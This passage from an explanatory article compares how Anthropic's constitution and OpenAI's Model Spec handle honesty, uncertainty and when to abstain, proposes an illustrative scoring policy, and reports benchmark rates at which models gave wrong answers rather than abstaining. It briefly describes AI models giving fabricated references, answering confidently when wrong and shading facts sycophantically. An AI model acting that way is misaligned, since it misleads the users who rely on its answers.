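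This rules out both giving in automatically when an archivist disagrees and insisting on a box number that the model has no evidence for. The constitution also describes something close to calibrated trust on the user's side. It accepts that people may rely on an AI they cannot check, as they rely on a doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that the source is reliable and their trust is sensitive to whether it is.

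OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is more specific about when to answer. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told models to express uncertainty when doing so would affect what the user does, and ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise give the last three the same score.

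Assigning numbers to the ranking turns it into a policy. Suppose, for illustration, that the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −3 points. A model should then answer confidently when it is more than about 91% sure, hedge between 56% and 91%, and otherwise decline to answer. Under this policy, it would not have given the patron a reference with a 25% chance of being real. It could still have told him which government department employed factory inspectors and where that department's records are.

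The Model Spec also tells models not to be sycophantic, and in particular not to change the facts in an answer based on how the user phrases the question. In the archive case, both documents would favour the reply that admits a probable error over the one that hints at concealment, because the model has no evidence of concealment. They differ mainly in emphasis, with Anthropic explaining the kind of honesty it wants and OpenAI ranking the possible outcomes.

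Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. When Claude Opus 5.5 failed to answer a question correctly on AA-Omniscience, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining half the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so 59% of the time. Some of those wrong answers may have been hedged, which the score does not record. Google's two models abstained far more often on the same questions, so a lower rate of wrong answers is technically possible, but they also answered fewer questions correctly than Claude did.
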